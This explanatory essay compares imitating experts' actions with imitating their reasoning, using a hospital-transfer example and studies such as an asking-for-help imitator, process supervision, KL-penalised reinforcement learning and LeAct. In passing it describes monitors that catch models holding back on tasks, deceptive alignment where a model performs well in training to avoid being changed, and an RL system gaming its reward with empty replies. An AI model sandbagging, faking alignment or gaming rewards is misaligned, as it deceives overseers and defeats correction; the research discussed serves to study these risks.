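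The hospital can also compare the clone with the nurse on cases chosen to be difficult, such as a quiet patient with family at the bedside. If the two agree on all 300 such cases, the hospital can be about 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than 1% of similar ones, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. This estimate applies only to cases drawn in the same way, and the comparison would not reveal a mistake that the clone and the nurse share.

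Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the network's internal activity whether, say, the patient has visitors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the clone may not be using it. To find out, researchers have to alter that activity and see whether the decision changes, the same test they would apply to written reasons. OpenAI is investigating monitors of this kind as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. But Bürger and colleagues think identifying the main factors behind a model's answer would require significant advances in interpretability research.

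If a small decision tree performs well enough, the hospital can use that readable model instead of the cloned network. If the hospital keeps the network and uses the tree only to describe it, the description is reliable only to the extent that the tree matches the network. A tree that agrees with the network on 95% of patients is not a reliable guide to the other 5%, which could include the network's worst mistakes.

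OpenAI's tests suggest that monitors can recognize many highly destructive acts from the actions alone. Subtle faults are harder to recognize this way. For example, if a model does poorly on a task, its actions may not show whether it was unable to do better or was holding back, but its chain of thought sometimes does.

These methods are mostly useful to people who have time to test a system before using it, and the doctor on night duty has only a few minutes to decide about one patient. But the hospital could rerun the clone for her with parts of the chart removed. If the predicted chance of transfer falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without the ward note and barely changes without the temperature, she knows to read the note and talk to the patient.

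## Is either kind of imitation safe by design?

A hospital can find faults in its clone by rerunning it with parts of a chart removed, but only in the cases somebody thinks to try. Some researchers hope to train a system in a way that rules out the worst behavior before anyone tests it.

The argument for action cloning is that a system that does only what a trusted person would probably do has no objective of its own to pursue to extremes. For example, a clone of the nurse would move dying patients to other wards to improve the mortality figures only if the nurse would do so herself. The argument for imitating reasoning is that a system can go beyond any recorded decision if people endorse each step of its reasoning. Nobody has to train it on results alone, so training doesn't reward tricks that only make the results look good.

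### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turned the argument for action cloning into a theorem. Its imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the person it copies, each weighted by how plausible it is. When the person acts, the models that gave that action a high probability gain weight. The imitator then considers a model only if its weight is at least a small fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

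For each possible action $a$, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree, and with the leftover probability $\theta$ the imitator asks the person to choose:

$$\pi_{\text{im}}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \text{leading}} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{im}}(a \mid h)$$

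Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far. On the surgical ward, two leading models might be the two rules that fit the nurse's first three cases, allowing for some inconsistency.

| | Gone quiet, alone | Gone quiet, family at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transfer if she goes by silence | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of transfer if she goes by visitors | 90% | 10% |
| Imitator transfers the patient itself | 90% | 10% |
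| Imitator keeps the patient on the ward itself | 5% | 5% |
| Imitator asks the nurse | 5% | 85% |

Goel and colleagues' method also responds to disagreement between candidate policies, but it does so by ending the run. This imitator instead gets an answer, learns from it and continues.

If one of the leading models describes the nurse exactly, the lowest probability that any of them gives an action can't be higher than hers. The imitator is then never more likely to take an action by itself than she would be, and when it asks, she chooses. So the total chance of any action is at most $1+\theta$ times what it would be if she decided alone. These factors multiply over a long run, so the imitator stays close to her conduct only if its requests become rare.

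Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the correct model starts with weight $w$, it stays in the leading group forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is finite, so requests for help become rarer over time. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the bound on its probability under the imitator shrinks much more slowly than its probability under the person. Unlike earlier guarantees, this one does not assume that the learner can start again after each attempt, which matters on a ward because a patient cannot be returned to their original condition for another try.

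In their toy example, an employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Only about three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

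The theorem guarantees much less. With $|A|$ possible actions, it limits the expected sum of $\theta^3$ to $|A|\,\alpha^{-3}(24/w + 12)$. Suppose there are two actions and the correct model starts with a weight of one in a million. To keep that model in the group with 99% confidence, the designer would set $\alpha$ to $10^{-8}$, and the limit would be about $5 \times 10^{31}$. An imitator could ask the expert at every step of any realistic deployment without exceeding it.

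### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee about unlikely events requires the correct model of the person to be among the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. The designer also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$. Finally, the world must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, so the guarantee no longer applies if a family accepts a decision from the nurse but fights the same decision from a machine.

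The guarantee compares the imitator with what the nurse would have done, even if that would have been a mistake. When an illness is new to everyone, the leading models may disagree and the imitator will ask her, but she can only guess. The imitator then treats her guess as a demonstration. The outcome should be about as good as if she had been in charge, but it may still be bad.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) accept the same limit in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They illustrate the need for help with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that knows nothing else can't find out which is which without risking permanent harm. Their learner asks a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on similar cases. Its average performance approaches the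 mentor's while its requests become rare, even though some mistakes are permanent.

Their guarantee improves slowly when situations have many features. With $n$ features and $T$ steps, the bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With ten features, halving the bound takes $2^{22}$ (about 4 million) times as many steps. The learner also needs a good measure of similarity. If it compared patients by vital signs alone, it would treat patients A and B as the same case and would not ask.

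Having the imitator ask the person when its models disagree doesn't help with facts that only the person can see. If the charts leave out the ward notes, every good model gives patients with A's vital signs the same 50% chance of transfer. Because the models agree, the imitator decides at random whether to transfer them instead of asking.

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* describes this as a general fault of action cloning. If $u$ is a fact that the expert sees and the clone does not, the clone learns

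$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_u p(u \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s, u)$$

Choosing an action this way amounts to guessing $u$ and then acting as if the guess were an observation. The clone acts as confidently as the expert but lacks her knowledge, and it gives no sign that anything is missing. It may then attempt something that only the expert can do successfully. A surgeon might cut quickly near an artery because she can feel its pulse, and a robot that copies her speed without her sense of touch could cut into the artery.

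### How exact does the copy have to be?

The block-stacking robot in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, which can succeed only slowly, imitates the person best by failing every time. The arithmetic shows that the safety rule itself causes the problem. A common measure of how far one pattern of behavior departs from another is the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

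The person never stacks slowly, so if there is any chance that the robot does, the divergence of the robot's behavior from the person's is infinite. If the robot always fails, as the person does 5% of the time, the divergence is only $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3. A rule strict enough to forbid everything the person would never do also forbids stacking the blocks slowly.

Christiano concluded that designers don't want such a strict guarantee. He thought it sensible to fall back on maximizing a score, such as a rater's judgment of how well the actions reproduce the intended behavior, though he hoped to avoid some of the risks of maximization. For tasks that people do badly, he suggested that the AI imitate a person helped by another AI, such as one that handles basic movements.

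Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever taken control of humanity. This is limited reassurance even about an accurate copy of a human, because nobody has ever had the opportunities that a very capable AI might have. Their argument also concerns extinction, not ordinary harm. A clone inherits the nurse's faults, and the theorem about unlikely events does not rule out a mistake she makes every month. Thirty copies of one clone would also tend to make the same mistakes on every ward, unlike thirty different nurses.

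Matching a person's actions doesn't show that a system has learned the person's motives either. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a model with its own aim might perform well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue that aim afterwards. Cohen and Hutter doubt that a pure imitator would do this. They argue that training favors whatever helps to predict the person's next action, so it doesn't reward any part of the network for planning beyond the current prediction. They add that a scheming part could contribute only by approving the output of the part that imitates. A part that always approves is useless, so training should gradually remove or repurpose it.

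They also point out that the 2019 argument was about reinforcement learning and claimed only that such deception could happen. Their reply is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about what training tends to produce, not on experiments. It also applies only to systems trained purely by imitation.

### Approving each step

Ought (2022), a research organization, makes the case for imitating reasoning in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought wants people to be able to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason. Its example is a review of the evidence on whether iron supplements would help a particular person:

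1. Clarify what kind of iron and what benefits the question is about, and how the answer will settle the decision.
2. Search for studies.
3. For each study, ask whether it addresses the question in similar people, whether it is a randomized trial or a combined analysis of such trials, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable.
4. Discard every study that fails any of these tests.
5. Summarize the remaining studies, or relax the question and search again if none remain.

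A designer could collect human demonstrations of each step and train models to imitate them. If someone asked about a supplement that no expert had reviewed, an action clone trained on past recommendations would have few relevant examples to learn from. The chain could still produce an answer, because checking whether a trial was randomized is much the same task for any supplement. Training would not require waiting years to see who stayed healthy, and the system would have no measure of success to game. Ought calls this "safety by construction".

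Unlike the nurse's explanation, these steps produce the summary. If a model wrongly marks a study as randomized, that changes which studies the summary includes, and a reader can trace the error.

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes describes a related proposal based on work with Christiano, in which people supervise how a system generalizes. Imagine a set of labeled photographs in which every husky stands on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the labels, but so does "a husky is a picture with a lot of white in the lower half". The method searches for the written instructions $z$ that maximize

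$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

The first term measures how plausible a person finds the instructions. The second adds up how likely a person following them is to label each photograph $x_i$ correctly as $y_i$. Both instructions predict the labels equally well, so the first term favors the one about the wolf-like dog. People then use those instructions to label new photographs, including huskies on grass, and a model learns to imitate those labels. The model never has to generalize to a new kind of photograph, because people have already done so.

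On the surgical ward, the method could reject the rule that patients need intensive care because they have no visitors. The rule fits the nurse's first three cases, but doctors would find it implausible. The winning instructions also couldn't be a mere rationalization, since people produce the labels by following them. But Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm, partly because nobody knows how to search efficiently through long texts.

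### When good steps lead to a bad result

Some judgments may not break down into steps. Barnes concedes that people who identify a dog's breed by looking for features described in words may do worse than people who recognize it unconsciously. She suggests adding pictures, or replacing the text with a neural network and notes on what its parts detect. With reliable detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats, even a blind person could label the photographs. Someone would still have to check that the "husky detector" isn't detecting snow instead of huskies, and Barnes is unsure what notes would let a person understand such a network well enough.

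A neonatal unit could write "Does the baby look sick?" as one step of a longer procedure. That step would require tacit judgment, which a model would have to learn from examples, as a model that imitates expert actions does.

Errors can also accumulate. If a result depends on 50 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. A checker that catches nine errors in ten would raise this to $0.999^{50}$, or about 0.95. These figures assume that any one error ruins the result and that errors are independent, and often neither is true. Wrongly discarding one study out of thirty may change the result little. If every model misunderstands what a randomized trial is, having one check another's work won't help.

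A chain of reasoning can reach a bad conclusion even when people would approve every step. At eight in the evening, it sounds reasonable to say that a patient who has been stable for the last hour can wait another hour for the doctor. But applying that rule twelve times in a row leaves him waiting until morning, which no nurse would accept. People who notice this usually start to doubt the rule. An overseer who checks steps one at a time may never notice, and one who rejects every surprising conclusion loses most of the benefit of letting the system reason.

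### Yudkowsky and Christiano on dividing up judgment

Christiano had a more ambitious plan for dividing up work. A person would tackle a hard problem with the help of many copies of a weak AI assistant, each working on a small part. Training would then produce a new assistant that imitated the whole group, and the process would repeat with this better assistant. In 2018 he and the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether this could work.

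Yudkowsky argued that a system made of good parts isn't necessarily good. He imagined decent people who each carry out a small operation in a huge computation that none of them understands. If the computation designed something harmful, they couldn't recognize it, so their decency wouldn't help. He also doubted that small pieces of work could add up to advanced thought. He thought a worker with only one day might learn algebra by the evening, but he didn't see how any number of such workers could invent a sophisticated method for training neural networks. They might manage it by mechanically running a program smarter than themselves, but then nothing would ensure that the program shared their aims.

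Christiano replied that he was not assuming that good parts make a good whole. In his view, harmful aims result from particular kinds of optimization, which reward a system for finding whatever scores well. He wanted to start with weak agents that did no such optimization internally and combine them in ways that increased their ability without introducing it. He agreed that the plan would fail if well-meaning workers ended up running a harmful optimizer. He also agreed that dividing up the work could achieve no more than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had little time. He thought the main disagreement was whether thinking can be divided up at all, and proposed settling it with simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

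They disagreed less about copying people exactly. Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but he thought perfect imitation would be harder to achieve than superior ability. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator, for example, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. He thought a copy that was a little less intelligent than the original might be safe, but one that only seemed human could hide anything people can't detect. Christiano also considered perfect imitation implausible. He hoped to ensure that flaws in the copy made it less competent rather than harmful. He said this would require solving two other hard problems: recognizing when an action has harmful side effects and preventing rare but serious failures.

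So even Christiano didn't think approving small steps would be enough by itself. His plan is most credible for work such as a literature review, where people already know useful steps, and less credible for colonoscopy, where the best teachers left out half of their steps.

### The price of going beyond precedent

The imitator that asks for help obeys a simple inequality whenever it acts alone:

$$\pi_{\text{im}}(a \mid h) \le \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid h)$$

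If no person would choose action $a$, the right-hand side is zero and the imitator never chooses it, whether it is good or bad. A system that reasons its way to a new action must violate the inequality. The literature review might recommend a combination of treatments that no doctor has prescribed, which could be a discovery or the result of an error about a single trial. Nobody can tell which from human precedent, so the patient's safety depends on the quality of the reasoning steps and of the people who check them.

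Imitating a person who has AI help involves the same trade-off. If the assistant only helps the person carry out their own plans with fewer mistakes, past human behavior is still a good guide to what the pair will do. It becomes a worse guide as assistants contribute more of the thinking, because the pair can then do things that no unaided person ever did.

### What later reinforcement learning changes

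Developers of language models usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning. To keep the model from drifting too far, they often penalize its KL divergence from the original imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this penalty may offer little protection in new situations.

An imitator that has never seen a certain kind of event can't be sure how the person would react to it. It might give a small weight $p$ to the idea that the person would switch to some strange policy $\pi$ afterwards. It then gives every sequence of actions at least $p$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it. After the event, therefore,

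$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{imitator}) \le \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

With $p = 1/22{,}000$, the total penalty for switching to $\pi$ is at most about 10, no matter how long the system follows it. Before the event happens, more demonstrations do not reduce $p$, because the strange model and the ordinary one predict the same actions. The published theorem is about an idealized imitator that gives more weight to simpler explanations. It shows that after a simple unprecedented event, a policy with nearly the maximum reward is available for a small penalty, even if the people in the data would never behave that way.

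The researchers also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, a language model, wrote a student's side of a conversation and a second system, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's. The teacher system earned more reward the more positive the student sounded, but its total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited in each conversation. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student's replies were then empty too, and the scoring program rated them as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns, and later ones added almost none.

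With a limit of 10, the teacher still tried to bring about mutual silence but succeeded less consistently. An automated judge preferred the original Mixtral teacher to this version in about 85% of comparisons, and to the other version in 89%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher this unresponsive, so the system had probably moved much further from real people than from the model that imitated them. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, though, and they say their systems were too weak to show the full failure their theory predicts.

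This result helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting claims. Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator has no good reason to believe that people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few special ones. An imitator that gives this hypothesis a tiny weight will rarely act on it without further training, but reinforcement learning can search for such rare behaviors and make them common.

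Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty against the imitator that asks for help. As long as the correct model is in its leading group, that imitator never overestimates the probability of a human action, so the penalty is at least as strict as one measured against the person. Any action she would never take would carry an infinite penalty. But nobody has a practical way to build this imitator for a large language model, and the resulting system would sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that any penalty of this kind could limit what a system more capable than people can achieve.

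Reinforcement learning can also correct the overconfidence that cloning can cause. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* points out that overconfidence lowers reward, so a system trained on reward can learn to ask about what it doesn't know. However, the usual KL penalty discourages this improvement as much as any other change.

Rewarding final results can also undo the safety argument for step-by-step reasoning. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that supposedly predicts how a position will change. That component needn't represent the game in a way people could recognize, because training adjusts all the components together to win games. In the iron review, a model that judges the risk of bias might learn to let through whichever studies lead to summaries users like. The step would still be called "risk of bias", so a reader who trusted the name would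 approve the step.

Ought expected strong pressure to train systems by rewarding the final answer, because this almost always improves the measured result. It noted that this had already become the dominant method in image recognition and language processing. It thought a small amount of such training would probably be acceptable if most of the system still consisted of steps trained for their own roles. A designer who wants to preserve that protection has to judge each step separately, even when rewarding the final answer would score higher.

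## Can one system learn from both actions and explanations?

The nurse's record for patient A pairs a good decision with a poor explanation, and a model trained on both learns to reproduce both. Researchers have therefore tried to improve the explanations before training, by having models work out reasons for unexplained decisions or complete the reasons that experts wrote down. A designer could also leave the nurse's explanations unchanged and look for cases where they conflict with her decisions.

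### Working backward from the action

Some excellent decision-makers explain nothing. A poker solver, for example, calculates how often to fold, call or raise in each situation and outputs only those numbers. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues at Princeton University (not the group behind procedure cloning) presented LeAct, a method that turns such output into reasoning a language model can learn from. It works as follows:

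1. The model sees a situation and a rough description of what the expert does there, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls". It writes eight explanations of why that is right. The description is rough so that the model can't copy the expert's exact numbers.
2. A program scores each explanation by how much it raises the model's own probability of choosing the expert's action.
3. The program keeps the two best explanations, provided they raise that probability at all.
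4. The model trains on the situation, the explanation and the expert's action, in that order. It also practices writing the explanation when it has been told the action.
5. The improved model repeats the process, for up to three rounds.

For a situation $s$, an explanation $x$ and the expert's action $a$, the score is

$$\Delta = \log p(a \mid s, x) - \log p(a \mid s)$$

The second term is the probability that the model chooses the action without help. The program estimates it by having the model reason on its own four times and averaging the results.

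Suppose a model reasoning by itself estimates a 50% chance that patient A will be transferred. It then reads four candidate explanations of the nurse's decision to transfer him.

| Candidate explanation | Chance of transfer after reading it | $\Delta$ (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| "He was talkative this morning and has gone quiet" | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| "He has no visitors" | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| "Fast breathing and a fever" | 0.6 | 0.18 |
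| "He is comfortable" | 0.2 | −0.92 |

LeAct would recover the cue the nurse never mentioned and discard the explanation she gave. But it would also keep the false reason about visitors, because this model happens to respond to it.

By Bayes' rule, $e^{\Delta}$ is also the factor by which seeing the action should raise the probability of an explanation. If the model mentions the patient's silence 10% of the time without seeing the decision, it should do so $10\% \times 0.9/0.5 = 18\%$ of the time after seeing it. An exact calculation would also correct for how much more likely the model is to write an explanation after seeing the action, but Yang and colleagues omit this correction because it is hard to compute. LeAct can therefore keep a reason that the model would almost never produce without seeing the action, and producing good thoughts was already the weak point of Hu and Clune's gridworld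 agent.

### Did the recovered reasons help?

Yang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, with LeAct and compared it with an action clone of the same model. The tests included several sizes of Leduc Hold'em (a simplified form of poker) and a simulated robot arm that builds structures from cubes. The errors below are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Action clone | LeAct |
|---|---|---|
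| Smallest poker game (error) | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| Largest Leduc game (error) | 0.498 | 0.092 |
| Card ranks never seen in training (error) | 2.110 | 0.716 |
| Building tasks with no solution in the training data (share of cubes placed correctly) | 0.398 | 0.578 |

The smallest game has only 4,032 possible situations, so the clone could memorize what to do in each. Memorizing stopped working in the game with about 80,000.

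In the third test, the models trained on twos, fours, sixes, eights and tens, then played with threes, fives, sevens, nines and jacks. LeAct did much better than the clone, but its error was still about 20 times the 0.037 it reached when trained on every rank. Yang and colleagues say LeAct made the failure less catastrophic but did not achieve clean transfer.

A control experiment supports the scoring step. The researchers kept one explanation for each situation from the same pool, chosen either by score or at random. The model trained on the highest-scoring explanations played better than the one trained on random picks. In another comparison, the researchers let the model reason first and kept whatever reasoning led closest to the expert's choice. That method's error on the unfamiliar ranks was 2.071, hardly better than the clone's, so having explanations in the data was not enough on its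 own.

The building tasks are weaker evidence for the score. The experts there were larger language models that gave only a single action each time, so the researchers replaced $\Delta$ with a cruder measure of whether an explanation brought the student's action closer to the expert's. A nurse also gives one decision per patient, not a full set of probabilities like the solver's. On building tasks that did have solutions in the training data, LeAct's attempts placed 35% of the cubes correctly on average, down from 54% before the LeAct rounds. Its best attempt out of 64 improved, but a hospital gets only one attempt per patient.

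LeAct also needed some initial explanations from larger language models, because Qwen3-8B could not play the games well enough to begin alone. The researchers trained each model only once per test.

In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between familiar and new cases. Their business assistant read a company policy and decided whether to answer a request, ask a question, use a tool, pass the case to a person or refuse. On the kinds of policies the assistant had trained on, they detected no gain in accuracy from reasoning before deciding, which took about 9 seconds instead of a tenth of a second. On 300 cases with unfamiliar policies, reasoning raised accuracy by 17.3 percentage points.

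Better demonstrations reduced the need for reasoning. After training on examples aimed at the boundaries between actions, the assistant gained 11.7 points from reasoning, compared with 16.6 after training on random examples. The difference was less clear when Han and colleagues repeated the test with reworded cases.

### Whose reason is it?

According to one of LeAct's poker explanations, the opponent's bet suggests a strong hand, calling still has some value against a bluff, and raising would mostly drive away weaker hands. This cannot be the expert's reason, because the expert is a solver that reached its strategy through a long numerical calculation. LeAct chose the explanation because it made the solver's action easier for the student to predict.

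With a human expert, the recovered reason might be the real one, but the score doesn't measure whether it is. If "gone quiet" and "no visitors" had raised the probability of transfer equally, they would have scored the same. An explanation could also raise the probability just by revealing the action, as in "this patient belongs in intensive care". Yang and colleagues report that explanations quoting the solver's exact numbers scored lower on average than the others, which suggests that the method mostly avoids this. But in a variant that trained on the model's own action instead of the expert's, 93.6% of the explanations merely restated the solver's strategy.

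A designer can still list the recovered reasons and let the nurse choose from them. Her choice would be better evidence than the score alone.

### Filling in what experts skip

Written explanations have the opposite problem, because the expert gives a reason but leaves parts of it out. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) studied this in competition mathematics in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*. People write solutions for readers who can fill in the steps behind a phrase like "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain", and they leave out their false starts. When the researchers trained a language model to imitate such solutions directly, it became worse at new problems.

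Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning shows a copy of the model the expert's solution and prompts it to work through the problem in full, as if for the first time. The resulting solutions are about four times as long as the expert's. Models trained to reason at length kept referring to the solution they had been shown, so for these, the model being trained writes the text, and the copy that has seen the solution replaces any word to which it assigns too low a probability.

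Mendes and colleagues warn that this creates a new problem. A model given the result of the next step may use a bad argument to reach it, for instance by ignoring the part of an equation that doesn't fit. They call these arguments rationalization shortcuts. A model that imitates the completed solutions word for word also learns the shortcuts, and then does very well on the problems it trained on but worse on new ones.

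To discourage this, they use another copy of the model that sees only the expert's intermediate results and final answer, without the reasoning in between. This copy is prone to jump from one result to the next. Training pulls the student's choice of each word toward the copy with the full solution, $F$, and pushes it away from the copy with only the results, $R$:

$$L = \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, F) - \gamma\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, R)$$

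Here $\pi$ is the student's probabilities for the next word, and the researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.1. For a single choice, the loss is lowest when

$$\pi \propto F^{1/(1-\gamma)}\, R^{-\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$$

Suppose the student can either derive a result or state it without deriving it. The copy with the full solution derives it 60% of the time, and the copy with only the results 10%. Under the formula, the student then derives it about 67% of the time. The formula therefore discourages shortcuts only slightly, and only where the two copies differ.

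The main experiment used 417 old competition problems, along with solutions that enthusiasts had posted online. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had failed to solve these problems in 32 attempts. The table shows how often it solved problems from other sets.

| Problem set | One attempt, before → after | At least once in 128 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% → 6.4% | 33.5% → 37.8% |
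| BeyondAIME | 4.1% → 4.3% | 41.0% → 46.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% → 8.8% | 51.7% → 63.3% |

The training made more problems solvable with enough attempts but hardly changed the result of a single attempt. This gain is useful in mathematics, where a checker can often pick out the right answer, but less useful on a hospital ward. Training on the completed solutions alone raised the 128-attempt score on BeyondAIME from 41% to 44%, and training against shortcuts added another two points.

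The method did improve single attempts on some simpler tasks, such as mazes, where the success rate rose from 13.5% to 20.6%. On a set of hard health questions, the total score stayed at 0.16, although the answers took somewhat more account of each question's context. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model weaker at mathematics, gained nothing, presumably because it could not fill in the missing steps correctly.

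### Does the expert's text still matter?

A model can also write an explanation when it has seen only the final answer. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on such explanations, combined with reinforcement learning. On the hardest questions in a standard mathematics test, the model found the right answer within four attempts 23% of the time, compared with 12% after training on expert-written solutions and 2% after reinforcement learning alone. Training on the expert's solutions did better in one of the other comparisons, by 53.6% to 50.2%.

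Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage to explanations that use wording the model might have produced anyway and that make the right answer more likely. LeAct's score measures much the same thing.

A calculation shows why knowing the answer helps. Suppose half of the explanations a model might write lead it to the right answer 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. Without the answer, its explanations lead to the right answer 50% of the time on average. If it knows the answer and adjusts by Bayes' rule, it writes the better kind 90% of the time, and the average rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$. An invalid argument that happens to reach the right answer counts as much in this calculation as a valid one.

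Mendes and colleagues tried a similar approach, using imitation alone, on their harder problems. Training the model on explanations it had written from the final answer made it perform worse than no training. The model probably could not find valid reasoning even when it knew the answer, and the expert's steps supplied it. So the expert's text seems to matter most when a problem is too hard for the model to reconstruct the reasoning itself.

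Both methods rely on the model's existing knowledge to fill gaps in the expert's explanation. A language model can work out a skipped line of algebra, but it has no comparable way to work out how hard a surgeon pushes a colonoscope. Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning also assumes that whatever the expert's explanation does include is correct. If a model completed "Fast breathing and a fever", it would probably write a long, respectable account of infection in surgical patients that still didn't mention that patient A had gone quiet.

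### Asking the expert where two imitators disagree

A designer could instead train one imitator on the nurse's actions and another on her explanations, then ask her about the patients they would treat differently. The second imitator must apply her stated reasons without learning from her decisions. Otherwise it could match her decisions while repeating her incomplete reasons, and the two imitators would treat every patient the same way.

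Suppose that, for the first three patients, the action clone has learned to react when a talkative patient goes quiet, while the explanation imitator transfers patients who are breathing fast and have a fever.

| Patient | Action clone | Explanation imitator | Ask the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Intensive care | Intensive care | No |
| B | Ward | Intensive care | Yes |
| C | Intensive care | Ward | Yes |

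A doctor could ask the nurse why patient C should go to intensive care when he has no fever and is breathing normally. This is more specific than asking "How do you decide whom to transfer?", and it may lead her to notice his silence. Asking about patient B could reveal an exception she hadn't stated, which is that she is willing to wait if a feverish patient is chatting comfortably. Nobody would ask about patient A, although her explanation for him was also incomplete.

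Suppose the imitators differ on 20 of the next 200 patients, and the nurse agrees with the clone on 17 of them. The designer can look in those 17 cases for something she left out of her explanations. In the other three, the clone may have learned a misleading cue, such as the visitors, or she may have been inconsistent. The designer should also show her some patients on whom the imitators agree, because both can be wrong. If she agrees with them on 30 such patients chosen at random, the designer can be about 95% confident that they are both wrong in fewer than 10% of the cases where they agree.

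The method could reveal cues that are in the record and that the nurse recognizes when shown the case, such as changes over time, combinations of signs, and exceptions to a rule she states too simply. It can't reveal anything the charts leave out, and the nurse might be unable to describe a cue like the look of a sick baby even after a disagreement had pointed her to it.

This arrangement is a proposal, and the closest tested methods differ from it. In *Active Learning with Multiple Views*, Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2006) trained separate learners on different sets of features and asked a person to label examples on which the learners disagreed. When learners disagree, at least one must be wrong, so each label corrects a mistake. Their method beat existing ways of choosing which examples to label on tasks such as classifying web pages. But they assumed that each set of features was enough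 to learn the task, whereas the nurse's explanations are useful here because they may not be enough to learn it.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) compared the reasons and decisions of five AI moderators on 600 online comments. The moderators were one language model with five sets of instructions, such as to focus on harm or on free expression. Wawer and Chudziak propose sending a comment to a person when the moderators' reasons are similar but their decisions differ. People had disagreed most about such comments, with an average disagreement of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average was 0.75 when both the reasons and the decisions differed, so comparing the reasons added little once the decisions were known to conflict. The study did not test whether asking a person led to better decisions.

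Some disagreements aren't worth the expert's time. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) points out that a rule of asking whenever an AI and a person probably disagree ignores whether the answer would improve the decision. The nurse's answer helps less when a patient would be equally safe in either place than when the patient might die on the ward, so the hospital should first ask about the disagreements that could endanger patients.

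### Expert time and oversight

LeAct needs only recorded decisions from the expert, but it also takes computing time, about 38 hours on a high-end processor for each round of the medium-sized poker game, plus whatever time the nurse spends checking the recovered reasons. Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning needs few explanations, but they have to be good. Mendes and colleagues estimate that a solution to a very hard problem could cost over $1,000. At $1,000 each, the 669 Olympiad proofs in their second data set would have cost about $669,000, but they used existing proofs with the author's permission.

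Comparing two imitators requires both decisions and explanations at the start. If each later question takes three minutes, asking about the 20 patients the imitators disagree about takes an hour, compared with ten hours for all 200. The nurse may not have to explain every recorded decision. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's driving model learned to write its reasons from examples separate from the general driving data. A hospital could similarly combine years of transfer records with a few hundred careful interviews.

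For an overseer, LeAct has the advantage of selecting explanations that change the model's choice during training. But Yang and colleagues mainly tested how well the finished model played, so a hospital would still have to test whether the model's explanations were faithful.

A reader of a completed solution has more steps to check but can't tell which came from the expert, unless the designer keeps the original alongside. Mendes and colleagues also instruct the model to use the expert's solution without ever citing it, so the training text misleadingly presents what the model was given as something it discovered. A model trained on this text may reason better, but it gets no practice in saying where its conclusions came from.

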